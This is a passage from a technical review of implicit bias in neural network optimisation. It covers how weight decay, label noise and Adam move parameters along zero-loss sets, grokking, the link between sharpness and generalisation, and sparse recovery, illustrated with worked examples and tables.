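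dY = −P Y dt,

where P again projects onto the tangent directions. This is steepest descent on the norm among the solutions. The proof uses the same trick as the theory of Li and colleagues: the gradient of the loss does not change Φ, so only the decay term can.

The theorem shares the main assumptions of Li and colleagues, that the loss is smooth, which excludes ReLU networks, and that the solutions form a smooth manifold on which the Hessian has constant rank. Boursier and colleagues also assume that the loss belongs to a broad class that includes polynomials, exponentials and logarithms, that the nonzero curvatures stay above some positive constant, and that the flow without weight decay stays bounded. The last assumption excludes classification problems in which the network can separate the classes perfectly.

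The path need not reach the smallest-norm solution, because it can stop at any point where the norm has no slope along the set. If the path converges to a strict local minimum of the norm, training with a small enough λ ends close to that minimum.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network's test accuracy jumps long after its training accuracy peaks. The standard example is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. Boursier and colleagues attribute the delay to the two phases, in which the network first fits the data with large weights and a rule that generalizes poorly, then slowly moves to a simpler perfect fit.

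*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives the same explanation and illustrates it with a model that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. The only training example is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any weights that add up to 3 fit it, including (3, 0, 0), which gives 6 instead of 8 for 2 + 5 + 1. From four starting points, training first moved the weights to the plane of perfect fits and then straight to its point of smallest norm, (1, 1, 1), which adds any three numbers correctly. Label noise would not have moved the weights along this plane, because the sharpness is the same everywhere on it.

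In a two-weight version, trained on 1 + 1 = 2, the training loss became very low within about 10 steps, and the test loss did so after a few hundred. Smaller values of λ gave a closer fit but a longer delay. With Musat's penalty, both weights end at 2/(2 + λ), which is 0.91 for λ = 0.2 and 0.995 for λ = 0.01.

Boursier and colleagues tested harder problems with full-batch gradient descent, which has no minibatch noise. In one, they used a product UVᵀ of two 20 × 10 matrices to recover a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half of its entries, with λ = 0.001. The training loss fell quickly, but UVᵀ still had many large singular values and predicted the missing entries badly. At about time 100, all but three singular values began to decay, and by about time 10,000 UVᵀ matched the true matrix. A smaller norm of U and V favours low rank, as in the matrix experiment of Blanc and colleagues.

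They also trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on 10 points from a curve made of three ReLUs. The network fitted the points by time 1 and came close to the true curve by about time 100,000. The theorem does not cover this network, which is not smooth, so the result suggests that the effect does not require smoothness.

In these runs the training loss is small but never exactly zero, so the remaining error might drive the improvement. Musat ruled this out in one simulation, in which a two-layer network learned addition modulo 37 from 70% of the pairs. The first layer moved gradually, and at each step Musat recomputed the second layer as the smallest one that fitted the training data exactly. Test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and perfect after about 2,000. Moving along the zero-loss set can therefore produce grokking by itself, at least when the second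 layer adjusts instantly.

The length of the delay also fits the theory. For models that are linear in their parameters, Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived a delay of roughly (1 − β)/(ηλ) steps times a logarithm of the distance to cover, where β is the momentum. On modular addition, a log-log plot of measured delay against this quantity had a slope of 1.01, where exact proportionality would give 1. The formula assumes that the penalty is part of the loss, so that momentum amplifies it. With decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights in a separate operation, momentum does not speed up the drift, so the drift is ten times slower at β = 0.9.

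### When a smaller norm does not help

Boursier and colleagues stress that their theorem concerns only optimisation and does not imply better performance on test data. Musat's model learns addition because the correct rule happens to have the smallest norm. If the intended rule were "three times the first number", the same example would still fit, but weight decay would move the model away from that rule.

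Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a case in which the drift ends with test accuracy at chance. Each input has one core feature, equal to the label (+1 or −1) times a small number ε, and d nuisance features of pure noise. The model multiplies the core feature by uv and each nuisance feature by its own weight. If there are more nuisance features than training examples, the model can fit the labels through the nuisance features alone. The slow phase then shrinks the core feature's contribution to zero, leaving a test accuracy of 50%.

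This happens because a faint feature requires large weights. With ε = 0.01, relying on the core feature requires u = v = 10, which adds 200 to the squared norm. With twice as many nuisance features as examples, fitting the labels through noise adds only about 1. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) reports a related result, that the choice of which norm to minimise among exact fits can change the outcome from perfect recovery to trivial error.

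Lowering the norm can also leave the test loss unchanged. Kim separates the tangent directions that change predictions on new inputs from those that leave the function unchanged, and only movement along the first kind can affect the test loss. On the hyperbola uv = 1, for example, weight decay reduces the norm without changing any prediction.

Some cases of grokking involve neither weight decay nor drift. When Gning and Dohmatob used fewer nuisance features than examples, grokking occurred without weight decay (λ = 0). The model classified the training data well through the nuisance features while it slowly learned the core feature. Its loss was still above zero, so the ordinary gradient drove the improvement. Too much weight decay prevented grokking, and with ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.001 the model never reached the target of 95% test accuracy. Boursier and colleagues know of no grokking in regression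 without weight decay. Blanc and colleagues' matrix experiment comes close to an example, since label noise lowered the test error long after the training error had reached zero.

### Weight decay against label noise

The two-parameter model allows a direct comparison of speeds. With both weight decay and label noise, the algebra behind the earlier identity still works, and one step multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by

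(1 − ηλ)² − η²r²,

where r is the remaining error, including the label noise. Weight decay thus shrinks the imbalance by about 2ηλ per step and label noise by about η²s², and the two effects add up. They are equal when λ = ηs²/2, which is 0.001 for η = 0.05 and s = 0.2. For smaller learning rates, weight decay is faster, because its effect is proportional to η rather than η²:

| Learning rate | Steps to halve the imbalance, weight decay alone (λ = 0.001) | Label noise alone (s = 0.2) |
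|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,900 | 6,900 |
| 0.005 | 69,000 | 690,000 |
| 0.0005 | 690,000 | 69 million |

Larger batches weaken label noise further relative to weight decay. Averaging the noise over 128 examples divides its effect by 128, so at a learning rate of 0.05, a weight decay of about 0.000008 matches it. An experiment with ordinary weight decay therefore needs a control run to show that noise caused any slow movement along the set.

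### What Adam lowers

Adam keeps a running average mᵢ of each parameter's gradient and a running average vᵢ of its squared gradient. It changes the parameter by −ηmᵢ/√vᵢ, with a tiny constant added to the denominator, so parameters with large gradients take small steps relative to those gradients.

*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* derives a slow equation for this method over 1/η² steps. With label noise, the average squared gradient of parameter i on the zero-loss set is s²Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Hessian. The running averages approach this value according to

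dvᵢ = c (s²Hᵢᵢ − vᵢ) dt, with c = (1 − β₂)/η²,

where β₂ is the share of vᵢ that Adam keeps from one step to the next. Meanwhile the parameters move along the set in a direction that lowers Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ/√vᵢ, with the vᵢ treated as constants. Adam's step sizes also rescale this movement.

Once the averages have caught up, the weights 1/√vᵢ are proportional to 1/√Hᵢᵢ. Since the slope of √Hᵢᵢ is the slope of Hᵢᵢ divided by 2√Hᵢᵢ, lowering the weighted sum then amounts to lowering

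Σᵢ √Hᵢᵢ.

The drift can stop only where this sum has no slope along the set. SGD with label noise lowers Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ, the trace, instead.

The theorem assumes a smooth loss, a compact manifold of solutions and bounded gradients. It also requires 1 − β₂ to shrink in proportion to η², so that their ratio c stays fixed. With the common values β₂ = 0.999 and η = 0.001, c is 1,000, so in practice the running averages adapt much faster than the parameters drift. The analysis omits weight decay, so it does not cover AdamW, the version of Adam that most language-model training uses.

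### One set, three destinations

The hyperbola cannot distinguish these methods. There u² + v² is both the squared norm and the sharpness, and Adam's measure, |u| + |v|, is lowest at the same two points. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* uses a different example, in which the zero-loss set is an ellipse tilted by 45 degrees:

L(x, y) = ½ ((x + y)²/(2a²) + (y − x)²/(2b²) − 1 − δ)²,

where the label noise δ is +0.5 or −0.5 at random. In the simulation, SGD moved to a tip of the ellipse, the flattest point, while Adam settled at a sharper one closer to a coordinate axis. For a = 2 and b = 1, the formulas give these end points, up to symmetry:

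| Method | End point (x, y) | Squared norm | Trace of the Hessian | Adam's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with label noise | (1.41, 1.41) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| Adam with label noise | (0.95, 1.58) | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.26 |
| Weight decay, no noise | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.83 |

Each method ends where its own measure is lowest. Weight decay ends at the sharpest point on the ellipse because that point is nearest the origin. Adam's result also depends on the coordinates. Rotating the ellipse until its axes line up with x and y changes the individual diagonal entries but not the trace at corresponding points, and the minimum of Adam's measure then moves to the tips as well.

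Whether Adam's bias helps depends on the problem. In the sparse-regression model with weights uⱼ² − vⱼ², SGD with label noise favours a small sum of absolute weights, while Adam favours a small sum of their square roots. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) have the same sum of absolute weights, but their sums of square roots are 1 and 1.41, so Adam favours concentrating the weight on fewer inputs. In an experiment with 10,000 inputs, of which 50 mattered, Adam's test loss dropped suddenly towards zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell gradually as the number of examples grew.

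The same experiment included variants of Adam that replace the square root of vᵢ with another power, as low as 0.01. Even variants with small powers showed the sudden drop. The theory does not readily explain this, because a small power barely changes the measure. Part of the gap between Adam and SGD may therefore have another cause.

Adam did worse than SGD at recovering a low-rank matrix with a product of two or five matrices. At similar training error, it ended with a lower sum of square roots but a higher trace and a higher test error. A low trace favours low-rank matrices in this model, but a low sum of square roots need not, because the sum depends on the choice of coordinates while the rank does not.

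Different optimisers can select disconnected pieces of the zero-loss set. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. If AdamW converges, its weight decay limits the largest individual weight, whereas Muon's limits the largest singular value of each matrix. They constructed a data set for two ReLU units on which the zero-loss solutions within AdamW's limit and those within Muon's limit lie in separate pieces. With squared error, every path between these pieces reaches a loss of at least ½, so drift within the zero-loss set could not carry one optimiser's solution to the other's.

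They also trained GPT-2 models with about 50 million parameters. The final losses were close, at 3.51 for AdamW and 3.48 for Muon. But the stable rank of a weight matrix, which measures how evenly its singular values are spread, was 61 with AdamW and 140 with Muon. These models were far from zero loss, so the difference in stable rank could have arisen during ordinary descent.

A smaller experiment shows that such differences can arise without a long drift. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer on three versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They stopped training on each task according to its test error and did not continue for long after the network had fitted the data. Starting from the same weights, networks trained with Shampoo,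 which rescales gradients with whole matrices, developed internal representations with fewer significant dimensions than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and they forgot less of the earlier tasks.

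## Does the noise always lead to flatter solutions?

Noise in SGD reliably leads to flatter solutions only if its strength in each direction is proportional to the curvature in that direction. Label noise on a network with a single output satisfies this condition. If a network has several outputs and some targets are noisier than others, the drift can increase sharpness without limit. Flatness does not reliably predict performance on new data, partly because rescaling the parameters can change flatness without changing the function the network computes.

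### Drift towards weaker noise

A random walk can spend more time in some places than in others even if every step is equally likely to go either way. If the walker moves often in some places and rarely in others, it spends most of its time where it moves rarely, because it takes longer to leave those places.

The same reasoning applies to SGD. Write C for the covariance of the gradient on a single random example. Over many small steps, SGD with batch size B resembles Brownian motion whose strength depends on the current parameters. The equation for the probability density of such a process contains a term that acts like an extra movement per step of

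−(η²/2B) ∇·C,

where the i-th entry of ∇·C is Σⱼ ∂Cᵢⱼ/∂θⱼ. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, this movement points to where the noise is weaker.

Uneven diffusion does not always make particles collect where they move slowly. Air molecules diffuse slowly through the gaps in a pile of rocks, but at constant temperature the air in the gaps is no denser than the air outside, because molecules cross the edge of the pile equally easily in both directions. In SGD, the noise at the starting point of a step determines the step's size, so steps out of a noisy region are larger than steps back into it, and the parameters collect where the noise is weak. Noise alone still does not shift their average position, because the parameters are more likely to end up where the noise is weaker but travel further when they end up where it is stronger.

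With label noise, the average position along the zero-loss set shifts because the loss gradient pulls the parameters back to the set after each noisy step. For B = 1, the formula's component along the set is −(η²s²/4) P∇tr(H), exactly the label-noise drift derived earlier. This drift leads to flatter solutions only because label noise is weaker there.

### Unequal noise and sharper solutions

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solved a model in which weak noise and low sharpness come apart. It is a network of k layers without nonlinearities, f(x) = Wₖ⋯W₁x. It learns from targets y = Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and ε is random noise with covariance Σε. They do not follow SGD step by step. They study a modified loss that earlier work derived as an approximation to what SGD minimises:

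F = L + (η/4) E‖∇L_B‖².

The last term contains the gradient fluctuation, the average squared length of a minibatch gradient. As η goes to zero, the minimisers of F are the minimisers of L with the lowest gradient fluctuation.

At a minimiser, the sharpness is the average over the inputs of Σⱼ ‖∇fⱼ‖², where fⱼ is the j-th output. If the noise is independent across outputs, the fluctuation is proportional to the average of Σⱼ σⱼ²‖∇fⱼ‖², where σⱼ is the standard deviation of the noise in target j. The two measures are proportional if all the σⱼ are equal, or if there is only one output. Otherwise, SGD can reduce the fluctuation while making the less noisy outputs more sensitive to the parameters, so the sharpness need not fall.

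The smallest example has two layers and two outputs, and its task is to copy two independent inputs of variance 1. Let hidden unit j receive input j with weight bⱼ and feed output j with weight aⱼ, where aⱼbⱼ = 1. The cross-connections are zero but trainable. The sharpness is

2(a₁² + a₂² + b₁² + b₂²),

while the fluctuation is proportional to

2(σ₁²a₁² + σ₂²a₂²) + (σ₁² + σ₂²)(b₁² + b₂²).

The fluctuation is lowest when aⱼ⁴ = (σ₁² + σ₂²)/(2σⱼ²), which gives these solutions:

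| Noise σ₁, σ₂ | Output weights a₁, a₂ | Input weights b₁, b₂ | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 1, 0.1 | 0.84, 2.67 | 1.19, 0.38 | 18.7 |
| 1, 0.01 | 0.84, 8.41 | 1.19, 0.12 | 145.7 |

All three networks compute the same function. The sharpening comes from the cross-connections. Noise in output 1 repeatedly perturbs the weight from hidden unit 2 to output 1, in proportion to that unit's activity. A smaller b₂ weakens these perturbations, but a₂ must then grow to preserve the function. The larger a₂ adds little fluctuation, because output 2 is almost noiseless, but it increases sharpness a lot.

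Xu and colleagues derive the sharpness for any number of layers. Let Σx be the covariance of the inputs and m the number of outputs. Let Q be the diagonal matrix of singular values of √Σε V √Σx, q their sum, and A the matrix of left singular vectors. If the layers are wide enough, every minimiser of F in the limit has sharpness

(k−1) q^((k−2)/k) (tr Σε · tr Σx)^(1/k) tr(Σε⁻¹AQAᵀ) + m q^(2(k−1)/k) (tr Σx)^(1/k) (tr Σε)^(−(k−1)/k).

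This is the lowest possible sharpness only if the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong across outputs. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σε, the sharpness lies between constant multiples of k√κ and kκ, so it grows without bound as the noise becomes more unequal.

The formula does not include the starting point, so sharpness rises during a run if it starts below its final value and falls if it starts above it. In a deep matrix-factorisation experiment, Xu and colleagues found that runs with very different initial sharpness converged to the same value.

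### Tests of the sharpening effect

In one experiment, a three-layer linear network with two outputs reached its minimum sharpness when the noise on both targets had standard deviation 10, but its sharpness kept rising when the standard deviations were 10 and 0.1. For the unequal noise, the formula gives a sharpness of about 258, compared with a minimum of 12. The rise stopped when Xu and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, which is good evidence that the noise caused it. Sharpness often rises under full-batch descent too, but that is because the loss itself can slope towards sharper regions.

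They also trained small multilayer, recurrent and transformer networks to imitate larger networks of the same kind, and a ReLU network to classify handwritten digits. Unequal noise led to sharper solutions in all of them. The effect levelled off when the noise was very unequal, which they attribute to the long time needed to reach the sharpest solutions. These results are less conclusive than the linear ones, because the runs with unequal noise also had less noise in total, which would slow any flattening. The imitating networks also had only 4 hidden units, compared with 100 in the larger networks, so they were not moving along a set of perfect fits.

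The theorem describes the minimisers of the modified loss, not the path of SGD, so it does not show whether SGD reaches them or how long that would take. A modified loss also cannot describe every kind of noise, as the circular example of Li and colleagues shows. Xu and colleagues use "label noise" for any randomness in the targets that the network cannot fit. This includes fixed errors in the data, which cause no drift once a network fits them exactly.

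Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise might explain why transformers become sharper when they learn to predict text, since a word like "the" is much easier to predict than most nouns. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' result for cross-entropy. Once a model predicts the true probabilities, the noise covariance equals the Hessian, even if some words are much more uncertain than others. Unequal noise could therefore cause sharpening only before the model predicts those probabilities. The digit experiment doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, even though it used cross-entropy, because its targets were randomly perturbed probabilities rather than classes drawn from the true probabilities.

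Networks with one output can also depart from the ideal case. Under squared error, an example with a large error contributes more to the minibatch noise but, close to a fit, no more to the curvature. The noise therefore has the same shape as the curvature only if the error sizes are unrelated to the output gradients. *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wang and Wu, 2023) proves a weaker form of this match for linear models and some two-layer networks. In these models, the noise changes the loss by about as much, on average, as it would if it were proportional to the curvature, regardless of the number of parameters. But this average does not determine how the noise is divided among the normal directions, which affects the direction of drift.

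SGD may also favour flat solutions before it settles in one valley of the loss. In numerical experiments, *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found an early phase in which SGD repeatedly escaped from sharp valleys and moved to flatter regions. Stronger noise prolonged this phase and made a flat final solution more likely. SGD can still drift towards sharper solutions later, because drifting along a connected set of solutions is a different process from jumping between valleys.

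### One function, many values of sharpness

In ReLU networks, as on the hyperbola, sharpness can change while the function stays the same. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) multiply the incoming weights of a hidden layer by α and divide its outgoing weights by α. The curvature falls by a factor of α² with respect to the incoming weights and rises by the same factor with respect to the outgoing weights. Choosing α appropriately can therefore make both the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large. In deep networks, the same rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once.

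Measuring the volume of the region where the loss stays low does not avoid the problem. Dinh and colleagues show that this volume is infinite around every minimum of a two-layer ReLU network with nonzero weights in both layers, so it cannot rank the minima. They also show that expressing the same model in new coordinates can make a chosen minimum flatter or sharper than the others.

These results refute the claim that a sharp solution must perform badly on new data. They do not undermine the theorems about drift, because SGD also depends on the coordinates, and rescaling the parameters changes the gradient step. Nor do they show that training reaches the rescaled solutions. *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) rescaled networks during training and found that their flatness soon returned to a typical value as training continued.

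One could instead compare functions by the lowest sharpness at which a given network can compute them. Rescaling does not affect this lowest sharpness, but the architecture does. For example, *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) points out that the product of L numbers that all equal 1 is 1 for any L, but the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is L − 1.

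Another response is to define a measure that rescaling cannot change. The measure in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) stays the same when one rescales whole layers or single units of a ReLU network. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) aim for a measure that stays the same under all smooth changes of coordinates. They use tr(G⁻¹H), where H is the Hessian of the loss and G is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to the parameters. A change of coordinates transforms G and H in the same way, so its effects cancel. They present a theorem that SGD favours minima where this measure is low.

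The theorem assumes that G is invertible and that barriers separate the minima, but neither assumption holds on a continuous zero-loss set. Moving in a function-preserving direction changes no predictions, so G is zero in that direction and has no inverse. These directions include the rescalings that the measure was meant to handle, and Dinh and colleagues had already noted that such a metric is singular there. Inverting G only on the normal directions does not help, because at a perfect fit under squared error, G on the training inputs is proportional to H, so the measure has the same value at every solution.

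The proof by Ahmed and colleagues has a further weakness. As they acknowledge, the probability of finding the parameters near a minimum depends only on the determinant of H. G enters because they multiply and divide by its determinant. Their bound on the gap between training and test loss also falls as the measure rises, although they take it to show that flatter minima generalise better.

Their experiments do not show that the measure predicts accuracy better than ordinary sharpness. They had to approximate G by its diagonal, which makes the measure only roughly independent of coordinates. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their estimate was consistently about 500 times the ordinary trace, so it carried almost the same information. On CIFAR-10, the measure was three times as high with a batch size of 128 as with 32, but test accuracy was better (80.3% against 77.3%).

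### Flatness and performance on new data

The evidence that flatter networks generalise better depends on which networks one compares. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a large comparison in which sharpness measures were the best of more than 40 predictors of generalisation. Zhang and colleagues also found a correlation for image classifiers trained with plain SGD, but it did not always hold with Adam or another variant of SGD. The probability that a network with random parameters computes the same function as the trained network was a better predictor.

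Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, focused on transformers. They found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation, even with measures designed to withstand rescaling. It correlated more with training settings such as the learning rate, whose effect on accuracy differed from case to case. In several cases, the sharper networks made fewer errors on data distributed differently from the training data.

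Sharp networks can generalise well, but Wen, Li and Ma (2023) show in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* that the flattest networks do not always do so. They study two-layer ReLU networks on a task where each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two. If the hidden units have no bias (a constant added to a unit's input), all the flattest perfect fits generalise, with a test error of at most about d/n for n training examples.

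Adding biases changes the result. One flattest solution then assigns a separate hidden unit to each training example and outputs 0 for every other input. With d = 30 and 100 training examples, it fails on almost all of the roughly one billion possible inputs. Another flattest solution uses four hidden units and is correct on all of them. Both have the same sharpness, so it cannot be used to tell the solution that memorises from the one that follows the rule. They are equally sharp because the squared length of the output's gradient on a training example is at least 2√(d + 1), about 11.1 here, and both solutions reach this minimum on every training example.

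To see which solution training finds, Wen and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) with one example per batch. In theory, this lowers the trace of the Hessian along the zero-loss set, as label noise does. The network generalised perfectly when it had no biases. With biases, SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but it performed far worse on new inputs, and the network's test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs.

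They then divided the hidden activations by their overall length, a simplified form of the layer normalisation in transformers. They proved that some of the flattest solutions for this network also memorise the data while others generalise, but SAM now found a solution that generalised almost perfectly. It also did so when they limited the size of the first-layer weights, which prevented SAM from lowering the sharpness by making those weights larger. Since the flattest solutions for this network include both kinds, something else about the training must have favoured the one that generalises.

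## When does the drift change what the network computes?

Drift affects a network's behaviour only if it changes the output on inputs outside the training data. Drift along the hyperbola uv = 1 never does this. But when a model can spread a prediction across several input features, label noise tends to move it towards a function that relies on few of them. In some nonlinear networks, label noise makes all the hidden units respond alike. These changes improve predictions only if the true rule is simple in the same way.

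### Movement that leaves the function unchanged

Any movement along the zero-loss set preserves the network's outputs on the training inputs. A change is function-preserving only if it keeps the output the same on every input, which *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) calls the strictest form of parameter symmetry.

Swapping two hidden units along with all their weights preserves the function, but the change is discrete, so it gives no direction to drift along. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also preserves the function, and this can be done continuously. A two-layer ReLU network with 100 hidden units, all with nonzero weights, therefore has at least 100 function-preserving directions, one for each unit. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear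 Networks* (2026) derives both symmetries for hidden layers of any width.

Rescaling changes both the sharpness and the norm. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that a quantity that changes under rescaling is a property of the chosen parameters, not of the learned function. A falling trace is therefore no evidence that a network's predictions have changed. Detecting such a change requires comparing outputs on new inputs.

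Movement that leaves the network's function unchanged can still affect later training on new data. For example, if the target of the product model changes from 1 to 1.1 and the learning rate is 0.01, a single gradient step closes almost the whole gap from (10, 0.1) but only 2% of it from (1, 1).

### Two features, one example

A model with two input features shows how drift can change predictions. Let its output be

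f(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = u₁v₁ and b₂ = u₂v₂,

and let the only training example be x = (1, 2) with target 2. Four parameters and one equation leave a three-dimensional zero-loss set. Two of its dimensions are function-preserving, because they change the balance between u₁ and v₁, or between u₂ and v₂, while the products stay fixed. The remaining dimension moves b along the line b₁ + 2b₂ = 2, which changes the function.

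The gradient of the output is (v₁, u₁, 2v₂, 2u₂), so the sharpness is

u₁² + v₁² + 4(u₂² + v₂²).

For a given product bⱼ, the sum uⱼ² + vⱼ² is lowest when the two factors have equal size, and it then equals 2|bⱼ|. The lowest sharpness at which the model can compute a given function is therefore 2(|b₁| + 4|b₂|), and the lowest squared norm is 2(|b₁| + |b₂|):

| Function | Lowest sharpness | Lowest squared norm | Prediction for (1, 0) |
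|---|---|---|---|
| b = (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| b = (1, ½) | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| b = (0, 1) | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Label noise favours b = (2, 0), while weight decay favours b = (0, 1). Both solutions fit the data and use a single feature, but they give different outputs on the new input. Label noise perturbs each weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so it penalises the larger feature more. Weight decay penalises only the size of the weights, so it favours the larger feature, which needs less weight to produce the same output.

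Suppose all four weights start at 0.5. Gradient descent without noise and with small steps ends near b = (0.44, 0.78), which predicts 0.44 for the new input. With label noise, the limiting equation of Li and colleagues changes b₂ by an average of

−2η²s² b₂(1 − b₂)/(1 + b₂)

per step. For η = 0.05 and s = 0.2, the prediction for (1, 0) rises to 1 after about 10,000 steps and to 1.9 after about 28,000. On the training example, the output only jitters around 2.

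The slow equation for weight decay gives the same expression with +2ηλ in place of −2η²s². If both act, the drift follows the direction set by weight decay when λ is greater than ηs², which is 0.002 here. Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.003 would therefore change the eventual prediction from about 2 to about 0.

The choice also depends on the units of measurement. If the second feature is recorded in larger units, so that its value is ½ instead of 2, label noise keeps it and drops the first. *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation* (Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion, 2022) describes a similar case in a model with weights bⱼ = θⱼ². For one training example with two positive features, the paper's criterion selects the feature with the smaller value.

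### Recovering a sparse rule

A preference for few features is useful when the target depends on only k of d features, with k small. Suppose there are also fewer examples than features, so infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Li and colleagues study this problem in the model with weights uⱼ² − vⱼ², where label noise pushes SGD toward solutions with a small sum of absolute weights if every input is +1 or −1. Statisticians already knew that minimizing this sum recovers sparse rules.

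Li and colleagues prove that SGD with label noise recovers the true weights, to any chosen accuracy, from on the order of k ln d examples. This holds for almost every starting point, with a small constant learning rate η and a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

The hardest part of the proof is ruling out the wrong stationary points. In the two-feature example, b = (0, 1) with u₁ = v₁ = 0 is such a point because the gradients of u₁ and v₁ are zero there, so feature 1 is never used. But the drift cannot reach this point from elsewhere. To do so, the logarithm of b₁ would have to fall to minus infinity, and label noise steadily raises it near the point. Li and colleagues construct a quantity that behaves like this logarithm near every wrong stationary point.

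Gradient descent without noise needs far more examples if it starts from large weights. Fitting the data then takes only small relative changes to the weights, and the model behaves almost like a linear one. This is called the kernel or lazy regime. Li and colleagues show that the expected test loss in this regime is at least (1 − n/d) times the squared length of the true weight vector, so n must be of order d. With k = 50 and d = 10,000, and ignoring constants, that means 10,000 examples, compared with about 460 for label noise. Gradient descent from small weights also favours sparse solutions, so this comparison does not show that sparse recovery requires noise.

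In *Shape Matters* (2020), HaoChen, Lee and colleagues had already proved recovery from about k² examples, or 2,500 in this case. Their theorem requires true parameters of 0 or 1, a learning rate that falls in three stages, and label noise of order τ²d², where τ is the starting size of each parameter. For τ = 1, the noise is about 100 million, while each true target is a sum of only 50 ordinary-sized numbers. Because the noise is so much larger than the targets, the theorem does not describe a gentle drift along the zero-loss set. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues note that the proof relies on noise strong enough to drive the weights towards zero.

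HaoChen and colleagues also show that the type of noise matters. If all the true weights are zero and there are at most a third as many examples as features, the parameters never settle into a stable distribution under isotropic noise. When they trained a VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 with large batches, label noise improved the validation result by around 15%, matching small-batch training, while isotropic noise improved it by only about 2%.

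Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues analyse training with label noise of moderate, fixed strength in continuous time. They show that it approximately solves a weighted form of the lasso, which adds a penalty on the weights' absolute values to the squared error. Below a certain noise level, the weights of irrelevant features shrink to zero exponentially fast, and the others fluctuate close to their true values. They simulated 40 examples with 100 features, of which 4 mattered. Gradient descent and SGD both found the true weights to within about 0.002, but only with label noise. The two methods behaved alike with label noise, which agrees with the theory that minibatch noise fades near a perfect fit.

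### Hidden units that respond alike

Drift can also simplify a nonlinear network. Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, study a network with output

φ(θ₁·x) + φ(θ₂·x) + … + φ(θₘ·x),

where φ is the activation function and θⱼ contains the incoming weights of unit j. They fix all outgoing weights at 1. For inputs of length 1, the sharpness is proportional to the sum of φ′(θⱼ·xᵢ)² over all units and examples. Their theorem covers activation functions whose first and third derivatives are positive, such as φ(z) = z³ + z. If the training inputs are linearly independent, the flattest perfect fits are exactly those in which all units respond identically to each training input.

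Suppose a network has two units with this activation function and one training example, with input x = 1 and target 4. If both weights are 1, each unit outputs 2, and the sharpness is 4² + 4² = 32. Weights of 0 and 1.38 also fit the example, but the sharpness is about 46. For the new input x = 2, the network with equal weights predicts 20 and the other predicts about 23.7, so moving to the flatter solution changes the function.

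At a stationary point, the sharpness has no slope along the zero-loss set, so its gradient is a weighted sum of the output gradients for the training examples. Because the inputs are linearly independent, φ″(θⱼ·xᵢ) must then be the same for every unit j. Since φ″ is strictly increasing, the responses θⱼ·xᵢ must also be the same. Every stationary point is therefore a global minimum of the sharpness on the zero-loss set, so the drift cannot stop at a worse point.

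Gatmiry and colleagues prove that, under a further condition on φ, which z³ + z satisfies, SGD with label noise reaches these flattest solutions from any starting point. For a small enough learning rate, it comes within ε of them in about ln(1/ε)/(η²s²) steps, ignoring constants. This guarantee is stronger than the one in Damian and colleagues' theorem.

Linear independence requires at least as many input dimensions as training examples, which is a severe restriction. Even when it holds, training may not fully determine the function. Every gradient with respect to θⱼ is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training never changes the part of θⱼ that is perpendicular to all of them. If a new input has a component perpendicular to all the training inputs, the prediction still depends on the starting weights.

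The tendency persisted in small synthetic experiments with more examples than dimensions. With 6 examples in 5 dimensions, the matrix of unit responses fell to rank 2, the lowest rank that could fit the data. With 15 examples in 10 dimensions, the responses of 30 units formed clusters.

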